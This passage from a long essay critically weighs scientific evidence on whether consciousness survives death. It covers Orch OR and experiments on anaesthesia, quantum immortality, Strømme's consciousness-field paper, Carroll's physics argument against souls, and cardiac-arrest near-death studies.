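Orch OR has done better in experiments on anaesthesia. Hameroff thinks anaesthetic gases work by binding to microtubules and disrupting the quantum processes there. If so, a drug that stabilises microtubules might make animals harder to anaesthetise.

Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this on eight male rats. They put each rat in a chamber with 4% isoflurane, a common anaesthetic gas, and timed how long it took to lose the ability to turn over when placed on its back. They did this several times before and after injecting epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

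After receiving the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness. Seven of the eight took longer, and the probability of so large a difference by chance was 0.0016.

The main weakness is that the sessions with the drug always came after the sessions without it, so the rats might have built up a tolerance to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could account for at most about 40 seconds of the difference. But when they left out eight outlying measurements, the 95% confidence interval for the whole difference fell to 13–43 seconds, which includes 40 seconds. Four other rats that never received the drug also took 69 seconds longer by the end of about 70 days of repeated sessions. However, the main group showed no sign of tolerance before receiving the drug, and its sessions with the drug spanned only about three weeks. The drug probably had some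 effect, but a control group given dummy injections on the same schedule would have made the result much more convincing.

Ma and Wang report that a later study in mice broadly replicated the effect with other microtubule drugs, and that another found altered sensitivity to anaesthetic gases in surgical patients who had received similar chemotherapy. It is therefore reasonable to think that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but they are not the only target. Isoflurane also strengthens the effect of GABA, and *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* identifies another target, a protein that releases calcium inside cells.

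None of this shows that quantum processes occur in microtubules. Neurons use microtubules to transport materials, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a gas that interfered with transport might weaken the signals between neurons. That explanation is compatible with a non-quantum theory of consciousness. The rat study also measured when an animal stopped righting itself, which is evidence about its experience only to the extent that responsiveness is evidence of experience.

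### Light in tryptophan networks

Experiments with light provide better evidence of quantum effects. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. Aarat Kalra and colleagues measured how far the absorbed energy travels from one tryptophan to another in microtubules in solution. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, it travelled about 6.6 nanometres, but only 5.8 with the anaesthetic isoflurane and 5.6 with another anaesthetic, etomidate.

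In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported superradiance in large networks of microtubules at room temperature. In this quantum effect, many molecules share an excitation and give off light together, faster than any of them would alone. The finding weakens the old objection that biological tissue is too warm for quantum effects.

But 6.6 nanometres is shorter than a single unit of tubulin, which is about 8 nanometres long. Orch OR requires billions of tubulins in thousands of separate neurons to share one superposition. Anaesthetics also reduced the distance by only 12 to 15%, and nobody has shown that a reduction of this size would make anyone unconscious. Most of these experiments used microtubules outside living brains, where there was presumably no experience for anaesthetics to stop.

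### Wiest's defence

Michael Wiest, whose laboratory ran the rat study, thinks the evidence now favours a quantum theory. *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (Wiest, 2025) draws on the anaesthetic experiments, the quantum effects at room temperature and brain scans by Christian Kerskens and a colleague. In 2022 Kerskens reported MRI signals that were in time with the heartbeat and weaker when people were asleep. He attributed the signals to entanglement, in which a single quantum state describes particles jointly, even if they are far apart.

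The scans would be remarkable if Kerskens is right. But a critic has pointed out that each heartbeat moves blood and makes the brain pulsate, which might produce similar signals without entanglement. Ma and Wang, writing in April 2026, knew of no independent replication. The scans also measured the nuclei of atoms in the brain's water, so they would be only indirect evidence about microtubules.

Wiest also argues that entanglement could explain why experience is unified. If all the tubulins share one quantum state, that state might correspond to one experience. Ma and Wang consider this progress but note that it doesn't explain why any particular collapse should feel like seeing red. Chalmers's hard problem applies to collapsing tubulins as much as to firing neurons. Penrose responds by treating some simple form of experience as basic, which brings the theory close to panpsychism.

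### What the theory implies about death

*Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, a 2026 review, cites an objection by Bernard Baars and David Edelman that microtubules are also found in plants and in parts of the brain that don't seem to contribute to consciousness. Defenders of Orch OR can reply that collapse is not enough and that living neurons have to orchestrate it. Hameroff and Penrose (2014) write that biology "evolved a mechanism to orchestrate such events" and to connect them to the activity of neurons. Without this orchestration, a collapse would produce at most a brief moment of something simpler than experience as we know it.

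That is a good reply, but it makes human experience depend on living neurons. If Orch OR is true, a person needs intact microtubules, a supply of energy and signals between neurons to experience anything. A brain that has permanently stopped working has lost the energy and the signals, and its microtubules soon break down. Strong evidence for Orch OR would therefore support the dependence thesis.

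### The "quantum soul"

Hameroff and the spiritual writer Deepak Chopra think the theory could allow for an afterlife. In *The "Quantum Soul"* (2012), they accept that consciousness in a living brain is "driven by metabolic processes". But they suggest that when the blood stops flowing, the quantum information that makes up a person's consciousness might move out of the microtubules and into the structure of space-time, where entanglement would hold it together. They call this scientifically plausible, but state that Penrose "does not necessarily endorse" it.

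For a person to survive in this way, something would have to carry the information, keep it coherent, make it collapse in an orderly way and preserve the person's memories.

| What survival would need | What does the job in a living brain, according to Orch OR | What Hameroff and Chopra propose after death |
|---|---|---|
| A carrier | Tubulin in microtubules | Space-time itself, at the smallest possible scale |
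| Continued coherence | Actin gel, ordered water and energy from metabolism | Entanglement, with no account of what protects it |
| Ordered collapse | Signals between neurons | No mechanism |
| Stored memory | Connections between neurons, and perhaps microtubules | No mechanism |

Death at least doesn't destroy space-time. Hameroff and Chopra cited unexplained noise in a German gravitational-wave detector as evidence that space-time carries information at scales that could matter to biology. The physicist Craig Hogan had suggested that the noise might come from the graininess of space-time. In 2015 he and his colleagues at Fermilab reported that a detector they had built to look for this kind of noise had not found it. Even a grainy space-time would need some way to take up the pattern of a particular person's tubulins, and Hameroff and Chopra don't describe one.

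Coherence is a bigger problem because of how supporters of Orch OR answered Tegmark. Hagan and colleagues compared microtubules to a laser, which stays coherent at room temperature only while a power source pumps energy into it. In the brain, metabolism would supply that energy, so microtubules would lose coherence once metabolism stops at death.

Penrose's formula is also a problem for this idea. E_G depends on how much mass is in superposition, and the mass of the tubulins stays in the corpse. If whatever leaves the body has no E_G, it never collapses, and on this theory it never has an experience. Hameroff and Chopra could reply that space-time can carry energy without matter, as gravitational waves do. They would then have to explain how much energy a dead person's pattern has and what makes it collapse in the right order.

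They also say that the information moves to "deeper planes", which they associate with faster collapses and more intense experience. But they estimate that faster collapses require more microtubules, and that a billion collapses a second would require all the microtubules in the brain. A dying person would have to reach these planes just as their microtubules were failing.

If the pattern did hold together, personal survival would still require memories. A collapse in a living brain can draw on the past because the neurons involved have changed with experience. Outside the brain, the pattern would contain at most whatever was in superposition at the last moment, which might be the sight of a hospital ceiling and not a childhood or a marriage. Hameroff and Chopra could add that a person's whole memory leaves as well, but nothing in Orch OR implies it. (The principle that physics never destroys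 information is a separate argument, and doesn't imply that the information stays in a usable form.)

Hameroff and Chopra propose the same idea to explain near-death experiences. The information would then also have to return to the patient's own brain and change its neurons, because patients later describe the experience. They don't explain how this would happen either.

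## Other arguments from physics, for and against survival

Some people argue that death can't destroy consciousness because nothing can destroy energy. Others appeal to quantum information, parallel universes or a field of consciousness that existed before matter. Sceptics also draw one of their best arguments from physics. Physicists seem to know every force that can noticeably move a particle inside a brain, and none of them comes from a soul.

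### Energy and information after death

The argument from conservation is short:

1. Consciousness is a form of energy, or of information.
2. Nothing ever destroys energy or information.
3. So death doesn't destroy consciousness.

The total amount of energy stays the same in any everyday process, but its form can change. When a spinning top falls over, its energy slightly warms the floor and the air, and all of that energy still exists after the spinning has stopped. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which it takes from food and gives off as heat. The energy you used to think this morning has already left your head, so if your consciousness were that energy, most of it would have left too.

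Information is a better candidate, because a person's memories presumably depend on how their brain is arranged. In quantum physics, two different states of an isolated system never develop into the same state. Its exact state today therefore determines its exact state yesterday, and in that sense nothing erases the information. (This holds only if collapse is not a real event. If Penrose is right that gravity causes collapse, two different states can end up the same, so nobody can consistently combine his theory with this argument.)

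The no-hiding theorem specifies where the information goes. Suppose you write a message in 0s and 1s, toss a coin for each digit, and change the digit whenever the coin lands heads. Someone who has only the scrambled message, or only the list of tosses, learns nothing about the original, because the message is now in how the two match up. Samuel Braunstein and Arun Pati proved in *Quantum information cannot be completely hidden in correlations* that quantum information can't be completely hidden this way.

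*Demonstration of the No-Hiding Theorem on the 5 Qubit IBM Quantum Computer* (2017) explains the theorem using a system that loses every trace of its original state, ψ, so that it ends up the same whatever ψ was. In outline, the change is

(system in ψ) × (surroundings in e) → (system and part A of the surroundings in F) × (part B of the surroundings in ψ)

The state F doesn't depend on ψ, so all the information about ψ is now in part B. Anyone with complete control of the surroundings could in principle recover it without touching the original system. Braunstein and Pati asked what happens to information about matter that falls into a black hole, but the theorem would also apply to a cremation if the universe is a closed system.

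If someone burns the only copy of a diary, the smoke, ash, heat and light together still determine what it said, because the ink affected exactly how the paper burned. A being who could track every particle, including the light that left through the window, could in principle work backwards to the text. But no page or sentence is left, and nobody will ever read the diary.

Experience is harder to preserve than a text, because it seems to happen over time. The smoke from a burned music box also determines which tune the box used to play, but the smoke does not play it. Even if some future being rebuilt the diarist from all the particles, that would not show that the diarist had been conscious in the meantime.

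Conserved information isn't enough for experience even in the living. When a patient goes under propofol, the exact physical state of the patient and the operating theatre still contains the same information as it did a minute before, yet most patients report no experience. Conservation also applies to the past as well as the future. If it guaranteed that you will be conscious in 2300, it should also guarantee that you were conscious in 1700, when all the energy and information that later went into you already existed.

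### Many worlds and quantum immortality

In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed that superpositions never collapse. In the many-worlds interpretation, which grew out of this proposal, every possible result of a quantum measurement happens, each in its own branch of the universe. Each branch's weight equals the probability of its result in standard quantum physics.

Some people infer that you will never experience death, because there will always be a branch in which you live. This idea is called quantum immortality. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, reports that Everett believed it himself but did not publicise it. (Everett died of a heart attack at 51, at least in this branch.)

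The usual illustration is a thought experiment called quantum suicide. A physicist sits beside a device that measures the spin of a particle once a minute. If the spin is up, the device kills her instantly, and if it is down, nothing happens. The two results are equally likely, so after n measurements the branch in which she is alive has a weight of (1/2)ⁿ.

| Measurements | Weight of the branch in which she is alive | Weight of the branches in which she is dead |
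|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,023/1,024 |
| 20 | About one in a million | Nearly 1 |
| 50 | About one in a thousand trillion | Nearly 1 |

The argument then goes:

1. After every measurement there is a branch in which she is alive.
2. She experiences nothing in the branches in which she is dead.
3. So whatever she experiences next, she will be alive when she experiences it.
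4. So she should expect to survive.

The third step is true, but it would also be true in a single universe, because anyone who experiences anything is alive. It doesn't establish how much reason she has to expect any further experience, and the fourth step depends on that.

Mallah thinks believers in quantum immortality misunderstand how probability works when every result happens. His objection concerns measure, the amount of a person's experience that a branch contains, which is proportional to the branch's weight. Each measurement halves the measure of the person's future experience, and the surviving branch doesn't gain what the others lose. If 1,024 copies of her were in separate rooms of a single universe, and half of those still alive died each minute, one copy would be alive after ten minutes. But none of the copies would have had any reason at the start to expect to be that one.

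A defender can reply that the rooms contain many people from the outset, whereas the physicist is one person who divides. Perhaps one surviving branch is enough, just as Parfit thought one successful transplant of half his brain would be. But people who believe in many worlds still care about the weights of branches when nobody's life is at stake. They would pay a lot to avoid a device that gave them a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of agonising pain. It would be very strange if the branches where the device hurt them stopped mattering once it killed them instead.

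According to *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses* (2023), most recent discussions reject quantum immortality, including those by people who accept many worlds. A common objection is that it violates the Born rule, which gives the probabilities of quantum results. The rule gives "down" a probability of one-half each time, but if quantum immortality were true, the physicist would be certain to see it. Only she could test this, by risking her life. Bystanders who saw her survive 50 measurements would have seen something equally improbable with or without many worlds, so their likelihood ratio would be 1.

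The philosopher David Lewis accepted more of the reasoning. In "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?" (2004), he argued that if collapse never happens, we should expect to survive, because it makes no sense to expect the experience of being dead. He found this terrifying. After a bad car crash, the branches in which you barely live have far more weight than those in which you walk away unhurt, so over the centuries you should expect to become more and more damaged without ever dying.

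Most real deaths are also much less sudden than the one in the thought experiment. Tegmark, who helped make it famous in the 1990s, has pointed out that it works only if the device kills her before she can notice the result. Someone dying of heart failure or dementia usually loses awareness gradually. In a branch where she is slightly less aware than before, she is still conscious, so the argument doesn't rule out her awareness fading until almost none is left.

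Even if all these objections failed, quantum immortality would mean never dying, which is different from persisting after death. The physicist has a working brain in every branch where she has experiences. The argument even assumes that she experiences nothing in the branches where the device has killed her. If her soul lived on in those branches, she would have no reason to expect to find herself in the branches where her body survives. Her family would also get no comfort from the argument, because they lose her in nearly all of the branches.

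### Strømme's field of consciousness

In November 2025 Maria Strømme, a professor of materials science at Uppsala University, published a paper in the physics journal *AIP Advances*. She proposed that space, time, matter and individual minds all arose from a universal field of consciousness.

Closer To Truth's *Strømme's Universal Consciousness as Foundational Field* explains that she took her three basic principles from Sydney Banks, a spiritual teacher. "Universal mind" is a creative intelligence, "universal consciousness" is the capacity for awareness, and "universal thought" gives the formless field its structure. Much of the rest comes from physics:

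| Borrowed idea | What physicists use it for | What Strømme uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry breaking | How a uniform field settles into one of several states | How formless consciousness takes on structure |
| Quantum fluctuations | How galaxies began as tiny irregularities | How separate things and minds began |
| Collapse | How a measurement gives one result | How universal thought makes one possibility real |
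| Excitations of a field | What particles are | What individual minds are |

Visser, in *Skeptical Scrutiny of a Bold Synthesis*, an essay written with the chatbot Grok, gives her formula for symmetry breaking as

V(Φ) ≈ (λ/4)(Φ² − Φ₀²)²

Here Φ is the strength of the field and V is its energy. V is zero when Φ equals Φ₀ or −Φ₀, and has a hump between them at Φ = 0. The slightest disturbance sends a field that starts on the hump down one side or the other. Physicists use a formula of this shape for the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, and experiments have measured the quantities in it. Strømme's use of the formula depends on the further assumption that Φ is conscious. Nothing in the mathematics supports that assumption, and the formula would work equally well without it.

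The borrowed parts may not fit together either. In the forum discussion *Could consciousness be a fundamental field?*, an anonymous poster who claims to be a theoretical physicist objects that the paper never properly defines the operation that represents thought. The poster also asks why a field that is supposed to exist before space and time obeys an ordinary wave equation, which already contains both.

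In Uppsala University's press interview *Consciousness as the foundation* (2025), Strømme holds that individual consciousness does not cease at death but returns to the universal field. This would be impersonal continuation. The philosopher Olle Lövgren compares individual minds in her theory to short-lived ripples on a sea of consciousness, and only the water remains when a ripple subsides.

The field might not even be conscious in any sense that matters to the dying. Lövgren (2026), in *Börja med människan, inte kosmos*, argues that every experience has some definite character, such as the exact taste of Sichuan pepper. Strømme's field has none in its basic state, and Lövgren finds the idea of such a consciousness incomprehensible. If he is right, it is hard to say how returning to the field would differ from oblivion.

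Strømme predicts that focused intention will shift the random behaviour of physical systems, that the brains of people meditating apart will show linked activity, and that wars or natural disasters will produce measurable effects in the field. Lövgren objects that "focused intention" is too vague to measure. He adds that these predictions test the theory only if their failure would refute it, and in that case the theory is already in trouble, because no well-regarded journal has published such effects. He overstates the lack of published evidence, since a few mainstream journals have published positive results in parapsychology, but Strømme concedes that the studies she cites are controversial and hard to reproduce. Even if people could influence random events while alive, that would not show what happens to them when they die.

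The paper caused a row in Sweden. In *Statement*, Brenner and Zabzine (December 2025) distanced Uppsala's physics department from it and criticised the university's handling of it. *AIP Advances* has since retracted the paper, according to a note dated 13 May 2026 in Uppsala University's *(Unpublished article) Consciousness as the foundation* (2025), and the university has withdrawn the interview.

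Göran Brusewitz, Tomas Videgård and Adrian Parker defend Strømme in Forskning & Framsteg's *Strømmes teori om medvetandet är värd att ta på allvar* (2026), arguing that decades of failure to explain how brains produce consciousness are evidence that neuroscientists are on the wrong track. But that failure supports Strømme's field no more than it supports Chalmers's psychophysical laws or Kastrup's universal mind. They also cite near-death experiences and experiments on telepathy, which Lövgren disputes in Forskning & Framsteg's *Nära döden-upplevelser ryms inom vanlig vetenskap* (2026). Whether that evidence is good does not depend on her equations.

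### D'Ariano and Faggin on quantum states

The physicist Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano and Federico Faggin, who led the design of the first commercial microprocessor, published a more careful proposal in 2022. They postulate that a quantum system in a pure state, meaning one not entangled with anything else, experiences that state. Physicists have established that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state or extract more than n bits from n quantum bits, although an exact description of the state of those quantum bits usually takes far more. D'Ariano and Faggin think their postulate and these results together explain why your experience is private and why you can never put all of it into words.

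The match is neat, but both results hold whether or not quantum states feel like anything, so experiments that confirm them don't confirm the postulate. The brain's warmth is also a problem, because decoherence entangles the brain's parts with their surroundings almost at once, leaving them without pure states of their own.

The postulate by itself doesn't imply personal survival. Faggin goes further in his book *Irreducible* (2024), where he compares the body to a drone controlled by a conscious self that doesn't depend on it. Augustine and Fishman had already used a drone analogy to show why brain damage is a problem for views like this.

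### Carroll's argument that physics leaves no room for a soul

The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, is mainly arguing against the idea that matter has mental properties. His reasoning applies even more directly to a soul that moves the body:

1. A brain consists of electrons, protons and neutrons, which interact through electromagnetism, gravity and the nuclear forces.
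2. Physicists have a set of equations, the Core Theory, that predict how these particles behave. Experiments have confirmed it for interactions in which particles exchange up to about 10¹¹ electron volts of energy.
3. Chemical reactions in living things involve less than 10² electron volts, a billion times less.
4. If there were an unknown particle or force strong enough to affect a brain, experiments would already have found it.
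5. So only the known forces move the particles in a brain.
6. A soul that made neurons fire would have to move those particles too, so there is no such soul.

An electron volt is the energy an electron gains when it crosses one volt. A sodium ion entering a neuron gains about a tenth of that. The Core Theory leaves out dark matter and the Big Bang, and it doesn't apply near black holes, but these have little to do with brains. Frank Wilczek, who named the theory, writes in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) that physicists have tested it far more accurately, and in far more extreme conditions, than biology requires.

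The fourth step is the surprising one. In quantum field theory, if an unknown particle can push an electron in your brain, then colliding electrons with their antiparticles should sometimes create that particle, and the harder it can push, the more often this should happen. Physicists have carried out enormous numbers of such collisions without finding anything suitable. A particle might have escaped them by being too heavy to create, but any force it carried would then have a range of only about

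range ≈ ħc / E

where c is the speed of light and E is the energy needed to create the particle. If E is 10¹¹ electron volts, the range is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly a fifty-millionth of the width of an atom. A particle might also have escaped by barely interacting with ordinary matter, but then it couldn't make a neuron fire.

This makes the old question of how a soul could move a body much more precise. It also counts against the transmission theory, if the consciousness transmitted through the brain is supposed to influence what people do. A radio needs a signal strong enough to move its electrons, and Carroll argues that physicists would have found any signal that could do this in a brain.

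### Whether the laws hold inside living brains

No particle collider experiment has been done on a living person's brain. The physicist Don Page writes in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020) that we have virtually no direct evidence on whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. Carroll accepts that particle experiments usually involve only a few particles at a time, so they don't strictly rule out new laws that apply only to very complex arrangements of particles.

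He thinks such laws are very unlikely. In the Core Theory, an electron's behaviour depends only on the fields at its location. A law that applied only inside brains would make the electron respond to the arrangement of billions of distant cells. Brains are also sparse by the standards of particle physics. If you divided one into cubes as wide as the electron's Compton wavelength, about 2 × 10⁻¹² metres, fewer than one cube in 100,000 would contain a particle.

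Experiments on living people provide a little evidence. Around 1900 the chemist Wilbur Atwater sealed volunteers in a small chamber for days and found that the energy they took in closely matched the energy they gave out. This suggests that the body as a whole conserves energy, but his measurements were much too coarse to detect a soul that moved a few ions.

A soul might not need to add any energy if it could influence which quantum result occurs. In 1992 the physicist Friedrich Beck and the neuroscientist John Eccles suggested that the mind changes the probability that a nerve ending will release its chemical messenger. Carroll shows what this would involve. The Born rule gives a result a the probability

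p(a) = |ψₐ|²

where ψₐ is the part of the quantum state that corresponds to a. A mind that affected the outcome would need a new rule, p(a) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ), in which M stands for something mental. Carroll admits that experiments with unconscious equipment would not reveal such a rule. But he calls it a "wild modification" of physics, and points out that nobody has specified what M is, how it changes or what f is.

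Page is right that the argument is an inference from other matter to brains, and it could be wrong. It is still strong, because physicists have found that the same laws hold in stars, rocks and living cells, and a defender of the soul has no independent reason to expect brains to be an exception.

### Souls that do nothing, and what physics leaves out

Carroll's argument doesn't apply to a soul that has no effect on matter. Such a soul could receive experiences from the brain and perhaps continue after death. But it would have no influence on anything you say, including "I have a soul", so neither a medium's messages nor a patient's story of leaving their body could be evidence that it survives. Carroll thinks a consciousness with no effect on behaviour isn't what we normally mean by consciousness.

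Other philosophers, including Philip Goff, reply that physics does not describe what matter is in itself. A physicist can tell you that an electron has negative charge, which means that it repels other electrons and attracts protons, but not what the thing doing the repelling is. It may be a simple kind of experience. On this view, consciousness needs no new force, because it is what the known forces and particles are made of.

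Carroll objects that experience of this kind would add nothing to an explanation of what people do. He also says it can't vary independently of the physical facts. Electrons have two spin states, and if each could also be "happy" or "sad", they would scatter off one another at different rates from those physicists measure. Goff's side can answer that experience isn't an extra property on top of the physical ones, so it doesn't have to change the scattering.

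That is a reasonable answer, and it may save panpsychism from Carroll's objection. But it doesn't support survival after death, because on this view your experience is the inner nature of certain brain processes, and those processes stop when you die.

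## Near-death experiences and the activity of the dying brain

Some people who survive a cardiac arrest remember floating above their body, moving through a tunnel towards a light or meeting dead relatives. If they had these experiences while their brains were not working, the independence thesis is true, whatever physics suggests about souls. Researchers have therefore tried to find out when near-death experiences happen and what the brain is doing at the time.

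### What people report

Near-death experiences became widely known in 1975, when Raymond Moody published *Life After Life*, a collection of about 150 cases. *A neuroscientific model of near-death experiences* (Martial, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) lists their usual features, including deep peace, a bright light, a tunnel, a view of one's own body from outside and a border one must not cross. Researchers identify the experiences with a 20-item questionnaire, and anyone who scores at least 27 out of 80 counts as having had one.

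Between 10% and 23% of cardiac arrest survivors report a near-death experience, compared with 15% of people after a long stay in intensive care and 3% after a traumatic brain injury. Scientific American's *Lifting the Veil on Near-Death Experiences* puts the figure for the general population at 5 to 10%.

Some near-death experiences are horrible. People describe hell, or the usual light and tunnel but with terror instead of peace. A few describe an endless void where they were completely alone. These people were still having an experience, so they can't have glimpsed the end of consciousness.

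*Near-Death-Like Experiences without Life-Threatening Conditions or Brain Disorders* (Facco and Agrillo, 2012) reports that the core of near-death experiences seems much the same across cultures, although tunnels and life reviews are more common in some than in others. In 1986 Satwant Pasricha and Ian Stevenson described 16 cases from India. People typically reported that messengers took them to an official with a book, who sent them back because the messengers had fetched the wrong person. Believers in an afterlife can explain such differences by saying that people understand the same encounter in familiar terms. But the similarities could also arise because similar brains react to danger in similar ways, so they are weak evidence for either side.

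People also have experiences very similar to near-death experiences when they faint, take certain drugs or narrowly avoid a car crash. *Response to* (Kondziella and Martial, 2022), a reply to a critic of their earlier work, states that no data show a difference in content between experiences during cardiac arrest and those during dangers that leave the brain unimpaired. The content of an experience, however extraordinary, therefore can't show that the brain had stopped working.

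### What the argument for survival needs

The argument goes like this:

1. Someone had a lucid experience during a cardiac arrest.
2. At that time, their brain was not working well enough to support it.
3. So a human being can have experiences without a working brain.

The first premise depends on timing, and the second on the absence of the relevant brain activity. Defenders of the argument also need cases of accurate perception without the senses, mainly because a memory alone doesn't establish when an experience happened. A woman who wakes up remembering a tunnel can't tell whether she experienced it during the arrest, just before she blacked out or while her brain was recovering. But if she correctly described something that happened only during the arrest, and that she could not have seen, heard or guessed, that would be strong evidence that she had the experience then.

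### Studies of cardiac arrest survivors

Researchers who advertise for accounts of near-death experiences will hear mostly from people with striking stories. In a prospective study, they avoid this by choosing in advance which patients to follow and interviewing as many of the survivors as possible.

The cardiologist Pim van Lommel and colleagues published the first large prospective study of near-death experiences in cardiac arrest survivors in *The Lancet* in 2001. They interviewed 344 survivors at ten Dutch hospitals, and 62 of them (18%) reported a near-death experience. The length of the arrest made no apparent difference to whether patients reported one. Van Lommel argued that if lack of oxygen caused the experiences, most of the patients should have had one. But patients differ in how they respond to a lack of oxygen, and some may have had an experience and forgotten it, as people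 forget most of their dreams.

Sam Parnia, a specialist in resuscitation, then led two studies that tested whether patients could really see from above. Parnia, Spearpoint and colleagues (2014) reported the first in *AWARE-AWAreness during REsuscitation*. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *AWARE NDE Studies*, the study's 15 hospitals put up about a thousand high shelves where cardiac arrests were likely. Each held a picture, such as an animal or a newspaper headline, that faced the ceiling so it could be seen only from above.

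The second study, *AWAreness during REsuscitation* (Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues, 2023), reported results from 25 hospitals. Staff hurried to each cardiac arrest with a tablet that displayed images upwards and headphones that played sounds to the patient, rather than relying on shelves.

| | Van Lommel, 2001 | AWARE, 2014 | AWARE II, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests | Enrolled survivors only | 2,060 | 567 |
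| Survivors | 344 | 330 | 53 |
| Interviewed | 344 | 140, of whom 101 completed a second interview | 28 |
| Near-death experiences | 62 | 9 | 6 |
| Identified a hidden image | Not tested | 0 | 0 |

In the first study, 78% of the arrests happened in rooms without a shelf. If the near-death experiences were spread evenly, only about two of the nine would have happened near a picture. Two patients remembered watching their own resuscitation, but neither had been in a room with a shelf.

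One of the two, a man of 57, remembered hearing an automated voice say "shock the patient" and looking down from a corner of the room at a stocky, bald man in blue. Hospital records confirmed that staff had used a defibrillator with an automated voice, as well as the role of the man he described. The researchers calculated that the patient had been aware for up to three minutes after his heart stopped.

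This is reasonable evidence that he was aware at some point during the resuscitation, but weaker evidence that he saw anything from the ceiling. He could have heard the voice normally, and he met the man in blue the next day, which might have supplied the visual details in his account.

In AWARE II, nobody could identify the image. The researchers report that one of the 28 identified the sounds, whereas Psi Encyclopedia says that none recalled hearing any. Both could be true if the patient gave the right answer without remembering the sounds. Either way, the sounds were played through headphones, so a single correct answer is not evidence that the patient perceived them without using their ears.

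How much the failures count against seeing from above depends on how often it is supposed to happen. If 10% of interviewed survivors would have seen the tablet, the chance that all 28 would fail to identify it is

0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05

If only 2% would have seen it, which was the share of patients in the first study who described watching their resuscitation, the chance is

0.98²⁸ ≈ 0.57

AWARE II is therefore good evidence against the idea that survivors often see accurately from the ceiling, but it barely tests whether they occasionally do. A believer can also argue that a person floating above their own dying body would be more interested in looking at other things than a tablet. That may be true, but this extra assumption makes the hypothesis harder to test.

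### What happens in a brain without blood

In 1943 Ralph Rossen and colleagues cut off the blood flow to volunteers' brains with an inflatable cuff around the neck. The volunteers lost consciousness after about seven seconds. During cardiac arrest, the EEG slows and weakens, usually going flat within about 20 seconds.

Brain cells can still be alive when the EEG goes flat. At first, they mostly stop signalling but keep an electric charge across their membranes by pumping sodium out and potassium in. When the energy for this runs out, the charge collapses, and the collapse moves across the cortex in a slow wave called a spreading depolarization.

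In 2018 Jens Dreier and colleagues reported recording this process with electrodes in or on the brains of nine patients with devastating injuries, after doctors had withdrawn treatment. The wave typically began about four minutes after the final fall in blood flow. It starts the chemical changes that eventually kill brain cells, but the cells can still recover if blood flow returns soon enough. The brain can therefore be electrically silent for a period and still recover, and survivors of cardiac arrest may have spent some time in this state.

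But patients can still have some blood flow while doctors are resuscitating them. *Lapses of the Heart*, a study of what survivors remember, notes that areas with no flow, low flow and increased flow may exist side by side for a while after an arrest. Chest compressions sometimes push enough blood to the brain to wake the patient. *Analgesic Use in Patients during Cardio-Pulmonary Resuscitation* describes people who groaned, opened their eyes or fought their rescuers while their hearts were still not beating on their own. Others showed no sign of awareness but could later recall what they had seen and heard.

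In AWARE II, researchers also saw spells of normal-looking EEG as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation, even though patients' brain oxygen readings averaged only 43%, well below the normal range. According to NYU Langone, Parnia's hospital, only 85 of the 567 patients had EEG monitoring. Only two of the interviewed survivors had usable recordings, and neither remembered an experience, so nobody knows what the EEG looked like during any of the six near-death experiences.

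### Surges of activity in dying animals and people

In 2013 Jimo Borjigin and colleagues at the University of Michigan found that the brains of dying rats briefly became more orderly. *The gamma-band activity model of the near-death experience* (Shaw, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team put electrodes in the rats' skulls, anaesthetised the animals and stopped their hearts with potassium chloride. About ten seconds later, the researchers recorded a burst of gamma waves lasting up to 20 seconds. These are fast brain rhythms, in this case of 25 to 50 cycles a second. They were more closely synchronised across different parts of the brain than when the rats had been awake.

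Gamma waves often accompany attention and perception in healthy people, so Borjigin's team suggested that a dying brain might be capable of heightened conscious processing. Bruce Greyson, a psychiatrist who has studied near-death experiences for decades, objected that total electrical activity had fallen sharply. He also pointed out that every rat showed the gamma surge, while only a minority of cardiac arrest survivors report an experience. Borjigin replied that the pattern of activity matters more than the total, and that patients vary much more than laboratory rats and may forget an experience.

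*Enhanced Interplay of Neuronal Coherence and Coupling in the Dying Human Brain* (Vicente, Rizzuto and colleagues, 2022) reports a recording from an 87-year-old man who died while doctors were monitoring his brain for seizures. He had bleeding around the brain after a fall and at least 12 seizures before his heart stopped. The table shows his gamma activity between 30 and 60 cycles a second.

| 30-second period | Power (μV²) | Share of all brain-wave power |
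|---|---|---|
| After the last seizure | 0.058 | 1.4% |
| Just before cardiac arrest | 0.140 | 5.6% |
| After cardiac arrest | 0.019 | 2.3% |

The gamma waves grew stronger before the cardiac arrest. Afterwards they were only a third as strong as they had been earlier, and they made up a larger share of the brain's electrical activity only because the other rhythms had weakened even more. The recording therefore does not support the idea that the man's brain became more active once his heart had stopped.

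*Surge of neurophysiological coupling and connectivity of gamma oscillations* (Xu, Mihaylova and colleagues, 2023) came from the same laboratory as the rat study. The team reviewed the EEGs of four comatose patients who died after their families agreed to have life support withdrawn. In two of them, gamma activity rose within seconds of the ventilator's removal, in some places to hundreds of times its earlier strength. Connectivity also increased at the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes, an area that some neuroscientists think is essential for consciousness.

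The surges in these two patients began while their hearts were still beating, and their heart rates had gone up. Their brains were running out of oxygen but still had some blood flow. The study therefore shows that a dying brain can become more active, but for the most part it doesn't show activity in a brain without circulation.

### Why a surge does not prove experience

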